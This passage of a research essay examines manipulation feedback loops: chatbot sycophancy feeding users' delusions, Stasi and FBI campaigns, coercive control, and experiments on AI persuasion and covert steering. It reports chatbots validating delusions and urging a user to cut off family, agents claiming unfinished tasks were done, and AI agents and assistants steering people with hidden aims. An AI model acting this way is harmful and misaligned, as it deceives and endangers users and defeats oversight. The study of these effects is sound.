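The chatbot's influence on itself lasted, though it was not especially strong at any one moment. Summed over all later turns, the effect of a single delusional message is about 4.0 for the chatbot's influence on itself, 3.0 for the person's influence on themselves, 1.6 for the person's influence on the chatbot, despite its strong start, and 0.9 for the chatbot's influence on the person.

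Chatbots also endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as people did, so a new endorsement often arrived before the effect of the last one had worn off. Multiplying the total of 4.0 by the chatbots' rate of 28.6 per cent gives about 1.1, close to the average of 1.09 in the table. The same calculation for people gives about 0.5, compared with a measured 0.39. By this estimate, most of the gap between chatbots and people comes from how often chatbots endorsed delusions, and less from how long the effect of each endorsement lasted.

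The loop produced part of that frequency. The estimates imply that, for a typical participant, only about 7 per cent of chatbot messages would endorse a delusion if nothing earlier in the conversation had been delusional. The rest of the 28.6 per cent built up as the conversations went on.

A language model can influence itself because its earlier replies are part of the text it continues. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) documented a small example of this. After answering a question wrongly, models usually went on to justify the answer with further false claims, which they could identify as false when asked separately. Those models are now old, but the newer ones in the chat logs also had their own mistakes in the conversation history.

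In the two-variable model, a chatbot like this has a d close to 1. The right side of the condition, (1 − a)(1 − d), is then close to zero, so even weak reactions between the person and the chatbot can keep the loop going. Public debate has focused on sycophancy, which Mehta and colleagues identify with the two pathways between person and chatbot. Their results suggest that a chatbot's ability to return to reality after endorsing a delusion matters at least as much.

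### How far to trust these numbers

The 19 people had suffered severe episodes and chose to give their logs to a study of harm, so the sample cannot show how often such loops occur among ordinary users, or how many people told a chatbot an odd idea and forgot about it the next day. With so few participants, the estimates of how much people differ from one another are especially uncertain.

The labels are also imperfect, though the statistical model treats every one as correct. Three human raters agreed only moderately about which messages endorsed a delusion, scoring 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for people's messages on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the language model marked a person's message as delusional, most of the raters disagreed about a third of the time.

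The order of events also doesn't prove cause. Suppose a man already believes that he has discovered a new force of nature, and asks a chatbot a neutral question about it. The chatbot declares the discovery real, and in his next message he states his belief openly. The chatbot's endorsement came before his statement and helps predict it, but he already held the belief. Psychiatrists have long seen patients with delusions about radio or television, and those technologies may have supplied the content of the delusions without causing the illness. An experiment could test whether chatbots cause delusions, but it would mean trying to make people deluded, which Mehta and colleagues rightly rule out as unethical.

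Researchers can experiment with milder errors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with AI systems amplified people's own biases. The effect was larger than when people interacted with one another, partly because the AI systems amplified biases and partly because of how people regarded the systems. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot can influence a person, though a slightly biased judgement is much milder than a delusion.

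A survey suggests that validation by the chatbot does not explain every case either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half from the users themselves and the others mostly from relatives and partners. Delusions were clearly present in 102 accounts, but only 50 of those described the chatbot validating the belief. Some people may not have mentioned validation, particularly relatives who had never seen the conversations. In other cases the delusion may have developed without this feedback loop.

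### What the conversations contained

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied what appear to be the same 19 people's logs, so their findings add detail to the measurements but do not confirm them independently. They developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote and had a language model apply them to 391,562 messages. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed moderately with the human majority.

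More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2 per cent it presented itself as sentient. The chatbots often rephrased what the user had just written, extended it a little, and added that it was unique and could have enormous consequences. The user then had a bolder version of the idea to respond to.

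Affection went back and forth in a similar way. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. This could be because people already attached to a chatbot write such messages and also talk for longer.

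Longer conversations give an amplifying loop more rounds in which to grow. If a disturbance grows by a factor of 1.05 each round, it is about 28 per cent larger after five rounds and more than twice its original size after fifteen. Half of the 4,761 chatbot conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but at least about 91 per cent of all the messages were in the longer half.

Starting a new conversation should help, because it clears the history that the chatbot works from, so Mehta and colleagues set all influence back to zero at the start of each conversation. But one user in the logs asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality and pasted it into one new conversation after another. A chatbot that remembers its user between conversations could have the same effect without any effort from the user.

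The consequences included the suicide of one of the 19 people and damage to others' careers and relationships. Similar cases have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies.

### Loops without a manipulator

None of this required anyone to want the users deluded. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated user who reasons perfectly. She begins undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot then reports a piece of evidence, and she updates her belief exactly as much as the evidence would justify if the chatbot were impartial.

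An impartial chatbot picks a true piece of evidence at random. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot instead gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent that evidence. It doesn't favour either claim or plan beyond the current reply. But if the user happens to lean towards the false claim early on, she voices it more often, receives more support for it and leans further.

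Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent certain of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became more common as the share of sycophantic replies rose, reaching half of the conversations when all replies were sycophantic. Even a 10 per cent share made a detectable difference.

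They also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user said. In the two-variable model, this amounts to setting c to zero. The user still saw many falsehoods, but she became certain of the false claim less often than with the sycophantic chatbot. So the loop itself caused part of the harm.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still select the truths that suited the user. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but only partly. Real people reason less well than this simulated user, so the percentages don't estimate how many people would be misled. But the simulation does refute the idea that only careless or irrational people can end up in such a loop.

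Whether a sycophantic chatbot counts as a manipulator depends on what its training rewarded, as with Ruth's imagined companion chatbot. The answer makes little difference at first to someone trying to help, and looking for a culprit may use up time that the person they want to help could have spent with a friend.

The loop can also make people lose the friends who might have weakened it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else and increased their trust in the chatbot and dependence on it. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe,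 and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. He later suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but this did not stop the spiral.

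## Documented cases of manipulation through other people

A chatbot's training can set off a loop that nobody planned, but security services and abusive partners have deliberately harmed people through those around them. The most detailed records come from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and the FBI. Evidence about abusive partners comes mainly from the people they abused.

### The Stasi's Zersetzung

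The Stasi used the word *Zersetzung* ("decomposition") for covert measures to break up opposition groups and wear down individual dissidents. According to BStU's *Die Methoden der Stasi*, teaching material from the agency that kept the Stasi's files after 1990, the Stasi had taken such measures since the 1950s, especially in West Berlin. The measures became more important in the 1970s, when East Germany was seeking international recognition. The government had officially committed itself to human rights, and embassies and press offices from around the world were opening in East Berlin. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), a text from a Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship, explains that the leadership still intended to persecute its opponents but wanted to do it less visibly. In 1976 Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, set out the rules for *Zersetzung* in Directive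 1/76.

According to the archive's commentary in Stasi-Mediathek's *Richtlinie Nr. 1/76* (1976), officers were to split and paralyse opposition groups and isolate their members from one another and from everyone else. They spread rumours to ruin people's reputations, and arranged failures at work and in private life to destroy their confidence. Ruth's failed probation is the kind of failure they tried to cause. Most targets belonged to independent peace, environmental or human rights groups, were active Christians, or had applied to leave the country.

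Mielke also wanted officers to combine true, checkable claims about a person with false ones that nobody could refute. A colleague who looked into one rumour might find it true and then believe the others.

Nobody knows exactly how many people the Stasi treated this way, partly because the surviving files have gaps. The historian Mike Dennis puts the number of operational cases, the Stasi's secret investigations of individuals and groups, at 4,500 to 5,000 a year between 1985 and 1988. Not every case led to Zersetzung. By some estimates, around 5,000 people suffered it persistently.

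One target was the writer Jürgen Fuchs, who had trained as a psychologist in Jena. The Stasi interrogated and imprisoned him, and the state then expelled him to the West. The Stasi continued its covert campaign against him in West Berlin, where it could no longer arrest him. Fuchs called Zersetzung "quiet terror". *Psychology and the fall of Communism* recounts that he published records of his interrogations in the 1970s and again in 1990 to expose how the Stasi worked, and that these publications started intensive research into its use of psychology.

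Fuchs died of cancer in 1999. Rudolf Bahro and Gerulf Pannach, two dissidents imprisoned at the same time, had died of cancer within the previous two years, and some people suspected that the Stasi had deliberately exposed them to radiation. The agency that kept the Stasi's files investigated and found no support for this in the surviving documents. Someone who has really suffered hidden persecution can't easily tell where it ended, and may suspect the persecutors of more than they did.

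The measures often worked through ordinary institutions. *Specific challenges of researching stress in the context of quiet political repression* describes how unofficial collaborators, employers, teachers and the police took part, so that targets faced trouble from many directions without seeing a common source. It cites studies in which victims had lasting damage to their mental and physical health, comparable to that from political imprisonment. These studies are hard to interpret because many people suffered more than one kind of persecution. *Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression* notes that there is still little research on the long-term effects.

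Since 1992, people have been able to read the files the Stasi kept on them. Christian Pross, a doctor who worked with victims of persecution, described a man he called Herr P., whose son had died by suicide. At the time, Herr P. knew nothing of the Stasi's many targeted attacks. He learned many of the details only from his file.

### COINTELPRO

The FBI used similar methods in a democracy. Between 1956 and 1971, it ran COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a series of covert operations against American political groups. The main account is *COINTELPRO* (1976), a report by the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church. The committee's staff studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and questioned many of the agents involved.

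The FBI approved 2,370 separate actions in five programs, more than half of them against the Communist Party. The other programs targeted the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black organisations, and the student and antiwar movements known as the New Left. FBI officials said they were protecting national security and preventing violence. The committee concluded that they were also defending the existing social order. For example, the FBI targeted two students because they had defended the use of a four-letter word at a free speech demonstration. It also included Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference in a program against "hate groups", and the official in charge admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

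Many of the actions were trivial. For example, agents anonymously mailed magazine articles to activists, hoping to change their minds. Apart from the concealed sender, this was closer to persuasion than to manipulation. Other actions changed what a target's spouse, employer or political allies believed. Agents accused people of infidelity to break up their marriages, contacted employers to get people fired, and falsely identified group members as police informers.

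In a violent group, a false accusation of informing could get someone killed. An FBI section chief testified that he was sure nobody had died as a result. When the committee asked whether that was luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure." FBI officials did report at least four assaults as "results" of their actions.

The programs remained secret until March 1971, when burglars took documents from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers. The FBI formally ended the programs the following month "for security reasons". According to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, lawsuits by the television reporter Carl Stern, the Socialist Workers Party and others then led to the release of more documents. The Church Committee learned of three similar operations carried out after the programs officially ended. It couldn't rule out others, because any records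 of them would be scattered among more than 500,000 case files.

It is unclear whether COINTELPRO achieved what the FBI wanted. Officials considered the program against the Klan highly effective, though the head of the COINTELPRO unit conceded that the FBI might eventually have managed without it. Officials were unsure about the program against black organisations. They were judging their own work and had no similar groups that the FBI had left alone for comparison. The evidence that the FBI harmed individuals is much better than the evidence that it prevented violence.

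### Coercive control

Coercive control is a lasting pattern of domination in a relationship, often between people who live together. The abuser isolates, monitors and intimidates the victim and regulates their daily life. British law now treats this as a crime. Evan Stark described the pattern in a 2007 book. As *Coercive Control and Mother–Child Relationships* summarises his work, it may involve little or no physical violence, and any violence matters mainly because it helps the abuser stay in control. An outsider who counts violent incidents can therefore miss how serious the situation is.

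*Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* (2026) reports on interviews with men whose partners had abused them. Some of the men had to account for their whereabouts all day, even at work. The partners tried to "poison" the men's relationships with family and friends, and harassed some of these relatives and friends until they stayed away. The men lost contact with people who might have helped them leave, which reinforced the idea that the partner was the only person they could rely on.

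The partner's version of events can then replace the victim's own. *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself* describes how abusers constantly contradict what victims have seen and felt, until the victims no longer trust their own perceptions or decisions. Each remark may seem unimportant, and the victim is often attached to the abuser because the relationship also provides security and support.

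Interviews like these can show how isolation works in particular relationships, but not how common the harm is. *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control* (Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 45 studies. Coercive control had a correlation of 0.32 with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.27 with depression. Differences in coercive control account statistically for about 10 per cent of the variation in post-traumatic symptoms and 7 per cent of the variation in depression. The correlations for psychological abuse in general were similar, at 0.34 and 0.33, although the researchers had expected coercive control to have the stronger links.

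The combined data came from single points in time, so they can't show that the control came first. Some people may be easier to control because they are already depressed. Many of the questionnaires also measured isolation together with other kinds of domination, so the review doesn't show how much harm isolation does by itself. About three quarters of all the studies the reviewers found recruited only women. Lohmann and colleagues give good reason to take coercive control seriously, but the claim that isolation causes later illness rests more on the victims' accounts than on these correlations.

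Much coercive control is done openly. One of the men in Northern Ireland said that his partner had taken his keys and told him he wasn't allowed out, so he knew who was stopping him. It would be hidden manipulation if she told his sister that he didn't want to see her, and he took his sister's silence to mean that she had given up on him.

### What the cases share

In all of these cases, the manipulators first learned a lot about the target. The Stasi asked about a person's family, friends and colleagues before it drew up a plan. The FBI had large intelligence files, and the Church Committee found that simply having them made it easy to see which personal weaknesses agents could exploit. A partner learns these things by living with the target.

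They also influenced the target indirectly by changing what other people believed. An employer who had heard a damaging story might dismiss the target without knowing where the story came from. The dismissal would be real, so the target would have the same difficulty as Ruth, whose colleagues really had become cool towards her.

Outsiders could have questioned these stories, but the manipulators weakened such checks. Abusive partners drove away friends and relatives. No independent court or parliamentary body oversaw the Stasi's methods, only the leadership of the ruling party. American institutions could in principle have restrained the FBI, but it hid most of COINTELPRO from them. One attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another that he could not have stopped it anyway.

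In coercive control, the manipulator also becomes the main person interpreting events for the victim. When friends stop calling, the abuser is the only one left to explain why. Eugene Torres's chatbot played a similar role after he cut ties with his family. The security services fit this pattern less well because they usually had to stay hidden, so they could explain events only through an informer the target trusted. False accusations of informing often left group members with nobody they could believe, which confused them more than it made them dependent on one person's account.

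The security services also relied on coercion. The Stasi could arrange for someone to lose the right to work in their profession or to be called up for military service. The FBI used a tax audit to distract a professor from politics. These measures harmed people whether or not anyone was deceived, so they are weak evidence of what a manipulator without such powers could do.

None of the records measure whether one reaction strengthened the next. In his directive, Mielke told officers to exploit and deepen existing disagreements within groups, which amounts to asking for each reaction to strengthen the next. But the files mostly describe what officers planned and did. A group that fell apart might have gone through many rounds of growing suspicion or broken up after a single damaging letter.

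### What limited these campaigns

Stasi officers had to prepare detailed plans for such a campaign and get a senior official to approve them. For campaigns against organisations and prominent people, this meant Mielke himself or one of his deputies. The opening of the directive, translated in *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"* (Mielke, 1976), deals mainly with spotting hostile activity and gathering material for new cases. It required senior officers to keep reviewing, training and recruiting unofficial collaborators for that work. Estimates of the total number of collaborators run from about 170,000 to more than 500,000, though most were not involved in Zersetzung. By one account, the Stasi had about three officers working on each individual target.

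In 1966, an unofficial Stasi collaborator with the cover name "Thomas Baumann" met a woman who was planning to leave East Germany secretly, and she gave up the plan. The Stasi's file documents the effort that went into influencing this one decision, including a written assignment with his signature and a report of a meeting with him.

The FBI was not especially fast either, as its 2,370 approved actions come to about three a week for the whole country. Headquarters staff weighed the harm to the target against the expected benefit for each of the riskier proposals. The FBI also depended on informants, and trials of Communist Party members had exposed more than 100 of these informants by 1956.

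Many actions were clumsy, and some were silly. The committee noted that a person could dismiss an anonymous letter as the work of a crank. Officials could also misjudge what an action had achieved, because people seldom explain why they leave a political group. A member who stopped coming to meetings after receiving a letter might have done so because he believed it, or for an unrelated reason such as a new job.

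Large organisations needed written records to coordinate their staff, and these records eventually exposed them. Outsiders learned about COINTELPRO after 15 years, and about the contents of most Stasi files only after East Germany had collapsed. A controlling partner may leave nothing in writing except messages, each of which may look harmless.

The targets could also talk to one another. Fuchs made his interrogations public while the Stasi was still in power, so other dissidents could compare them with their own. Someone who shows a friend an anonymous letter about that friend gives them a chance to answer it. False accusations of informing may have done so much damage partly because they made people afraid to have this conversation. There is little evidence that sharing information stopped a whole campaign while it was running, though it can more plausibly protect a particular friendship.

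### What AI agents could change

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can act for its user, for example by sending messages or arranging meetings. Of the limits on this kind of manipulation, such agents seem most likely to relax the need for labour. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* that agents already complete some tasks far faster than people, who read more slowly and can maintain fewer relationships. To find out what twenty acquaintances thought of a dissident, the Stasi needed informers, meetings and reports. An agent with access to the acquaintances' messages could read them in minutes. It could also keep writing to all twenty for months without tiring. This is an inference from what agents do elsewhere, because the evidence on agents manipulating people through their friends is very limited.

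An experiment by Chugh and colleagues comes close. It tested whether one AI agent could get a mutual acquaintance's agent to invite a target to a gathering without revealing who was behind the invitation. All the participants were simulated agents representing imaginary people, so there was no human target.

This usually failed. When all the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in 10 per cent of runs the target received and accepted the invitation and the intermediary kept the instigator's identity secret. When the intermediary used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the invitation succeeded in 20 per cent of runs, but the instigator never stayed hidden. In at least one of those runs, the intermediary told the target who had asked for the invitation. In the failed runs, the instigator's agent often refused to send the request, or the intermediary didn't invite the target.

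These percentages probably come from ten runs for each set of models, as in the paper's other experiments. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the experiment shows that this can happen but only roughly how often. The experiment also ended with an invitation, and the researchers didn't test whether a string of such contacts could change what a group of people believed about someone.

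A low success rate is less reassuring if trying again takes almost no effort. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. In practice, a refusal might make later refusals more likely, and an intermediary might warn the target. The Stasi risked such a warning whenever it tried to recruit someone. With AI agents, the risk depends on whether they remember suspicious requests and tell anyone about them.

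Other experiments in the paper suggest that honest intermediaries may be a bigger weakness than willing accomplices. The agents refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on false statements that their own users had given them as fact. The agents that received these statements often acted on them without checking. When all the agents used GPT-5.4, a false claim that another appointment had been cancelled changed the recipient's plans in every run. When one of the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, this happened in 20 to 30 per cent of runs, though the researchers had developed the false claims using only GPT-5.4. The agent that passed on the claim was like an employer repeating a rumour from the FBI.

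Agents may also make it easier to learn about a target. In another experiment, several agents made separate requests about a professor's availability, and his agent revealed appointments from his calendar in every run. Each request looked ordinary by itself, so someone would have had to see all the conversations together to notice the problem.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent running a campaign like these against a real person through their friends. Companion chatbots have encouraged people to withdraw from their families, but they did so by talking to those people directly. It is still conjecture that AI agents could go from a simulated invitation to a campaign lasting months.

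An agent still needs access to the people around the target, and those people still need a reason to believe it. Ruth's colleagues would probably take a remark from Colin more seriously than a message from an unknown account. The risk is greater when an agent writes on behalf of someone the colleagues already trust, or when they all rely on the same chatbot.

Agents also still make social mistakes. In experiments by Chugh and colleagues, two GPT-5.4 agents exchanged an average of 162 messages to arrange one meeting between a student and a professor, mostly because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that misrepresented what people wanted or who had authority, and that claimed to have finished tasks when they hadn't. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without making sure that the secret was gone. Such mistakes would have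 many chances to show in a campaign that depended on months of plausible behaviour towards many people. More capable agents will presumably make fewer mistakes, so defenders should not count on this limit lasting.

Records could become a stronger limit on agents than they were on the Stasi, because agents communicate in text that a computer can store automatically. Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent sign its messages and keep a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, which would show who sent what and when. But each agent would hold only its own conversations, so an investigator would still have to combine several people's records while protecting their privacy. If the company that runs the agent is the suspect, someone outside it needs access to the records.

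People can still compare notes, as long as their views are independent. Suppose three of Ruth's friends each ask the same chatbot why she has become so distant, and it gives them all the same wrong explanation. When they talk to one another, their agreement will seem to confirm it, and one of them would have to ask Ruth to find out that it's wrong.

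## How far AI systems can move people

An AI agent that wrote to all of a dissident's acquaintances for months would achieve nothing unless it changed some of their minds. Researchers have measured how well AI systems can persuade people, but mostly in short, one-on-one conversations about politics. Nearly all of these experiments test persuasion by any means, including good reasons as well as manipulation, and only a few gave the AI a hidden aim.

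### One conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to take a particular position. The paper reports 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000, presumably because many people took part more than once. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

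A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message the same model wrote. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. On average, someone who started at 40, mildly against a policy, would be undecided at 50 after the conversation and at about 44 a month later.

Much of the persuasion seems to have come from factual claims. Models told to supply information moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Giving the models people's opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added surprisingly little, 0.4 points on average.

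### Against skilled human persuaders

A second series of experiments compared AI with people skilled at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people to be persuaded and didn't tell them whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The table gives the average shift on the 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

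| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
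| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much material it can supply, rather than from a better understanding of the other person. This advantage may be of little use to a hidden manipulator, because a colleague who answered every question with 300 words of evidence would soon seem odd. Colin's remark to Ruth, for example, was one sentence long.

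In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation can still have a small effect months later, but a large change needs something to renew it, as her colleagues' coolness did in Ruth's case.

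### From opinions to actions

The same researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

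*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a more public act, signing a real petition with a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, again compared with a neutral chat. The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, but with only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link. The AI mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause.

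These actions took little effort, and the researchers measured them right after the conversation. But an action can still have effects after the person's opinion has changed. Someone who sends her sister an angry message after talking to a chatbot may feel differently the next week, when her sister has already read it and replied.

Kobi Hackenburg led all three projects, and the participants were mostly people who take online surveys for pay. The results agree well with one another, but they share a weakness, since participants were paid to have the conversations.

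### When the AI hides its aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to hidden manipulation in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants. The first tried to help, the second secretly aimed to steer participants towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants considered imaginary situations involving either money, such as choosing a product, or emotions, such as settling a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones.

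In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases after talking to the second assistant, compared with 12.8 per cent after talking to the helpful one. In the financial situations, the figures were 62.3 and 35.8 per cent according to the paper's abstract, but 61.4 and 28.3 per cent according to its results section. The list of tactics hardly changed how often people switched. At least three quarters of the participants who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful. Fewer than a third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers didn't ask about this directly.

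The effects are large, but the participants risked neither money nor a friendship, and they had little reason to doubt an assistant that the researchers had given them. The researchers measured preferences only right after the conversation, so they could not tell how long the effects lasted. The study was also small, but Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since studied harmful manipulation with 10,101 people.

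Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes a related experiment by Anthropic. Fifty professional analysts assessed an advice programme for an imaginary farming cooperative using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. For every choice, the researchers tossed a coin to pick an option and secretly set the agent to favour it, but forbade the agent to distort the data.

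The analysts chose their agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Those who already had a view switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, but in only 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, 52 per cent considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Anthropic had exaggerated the agents' preferences. The agents also gave real reasons, so they were closer to one-sided advisers than to Sabour's assistants. Even so, the analysts were experts working in their own field, and many didn't notice how much the agent had influenced them.

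### Eight weeks of stealth

Outside such experiments, a chatbot may have few opportunities to persuade. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

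Eight weeks of secret arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how far people's answers spread around the average.) On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were similar in size, each had about a thousand people, which makes an effect of 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into an openly persuasive conversation.

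Perhaps the policy seldom came up. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8 and 40 per cent of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey, and far fewer would ask about one economic policy. Suppose that one participant in ten did, and that the secret argument worked as well on them as the open one. The average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla measured. But the average would be the same if everyone had raised the topic and the secret argument had been a tenth as strong as the open one, so we can't use the average to distinguish between these possibilities.

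A secret argument may well be weaker than an open one, because a chatbot posing as a neutral assistant can't make dozens of claims. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a side shifted people's views, while models that simply discussed the topic had no detectable effect. Kalla's chatbot did argue, but the better it blended in with ordinary help, the more it would have resembled the models that only discussed the topic.

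Openness alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, found that removing the facts from the AI's arguments weakened the effect, but telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken it. A persuader with good factual arguments may therefore gain little from hiding its purpose.

The open conversation also had the advantage of coming after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade before Kalla measured it. If it later faded as much as the AI's effect did in the comparison with expert persuaders, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain.

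Political campaigns also struggle to start conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations with its AI agents, or roughly one for every 86 messages. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes two experiments by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who concluded that this difficulty greatly limits what political chatbots can do. AI persuasion is cheaper than traditional methods, but not by enough to transform a campaign. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues put its cost at 48 to 75 dollars per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with 100 dollars for traditional methods.

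Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least 187 million dollars on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it Republican money, yet the Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because an AI-generated video is not a conversation and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* also caution that some foreign influence campaigns may not have been discovered yet.

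### Would the result hold for personal decisions?

Someone who discusses her marriage with a chatbot every evening already gives the chatbot her attention and raises the topic herself. If the effect in Kalla's study was small because the policy seldom came up, the same chatbot could have a much larger effect on her.

Ruth may also have less information from other sources about whether her colleagues like her than about a topic such as tax policy, which newspapers cover. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), short conversations with chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, while similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the US because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates. If so, people should be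 easier to move on questions they have heard little about.

On the other hand, people know their own lives and can often check what a chatbot tells them about their friends. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, participants switched to harmful options 32 per cent of the time in emotional situations and 49 per cent of the time in financial ones, across all three assistants. But checking only helps if it gives an independent answer, and Ruth could not get one from her colleagues' behaviour.

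There seems to be no field experiment like Kalla's on personal decisions. Until there is one, it would be a mistake to cite 0.034 to reassure the family of someone who confides in a chatbot every day. It would be just as wrong to tell them that she has a 42 per cent chance of making a harmful choice, since that figure comes from imaginary dilemmas.

An average can also hide rare but severe effects. If a chatbot left 99 people out of 100 unmoved and shifted the other by 3.4 standard deviations, the average shift would be 0.034 standard deviations. Kalla's result gives no reason to think this happened, but a study that reports only an average could miss cases like the 19 people who developed delusions.

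### Whether anyone changed the people around the participants

In all of these experiments, participants talked to an AI or a stranger, and nobody tried to change how their friends and colleagues treated them. The experiments therefore test only the first step of a loop like Ruth's, which is how far a remark moves the person who hears it. They leave out other people's reactions, which more than doubled the remark's total effect in the damped version of the model.

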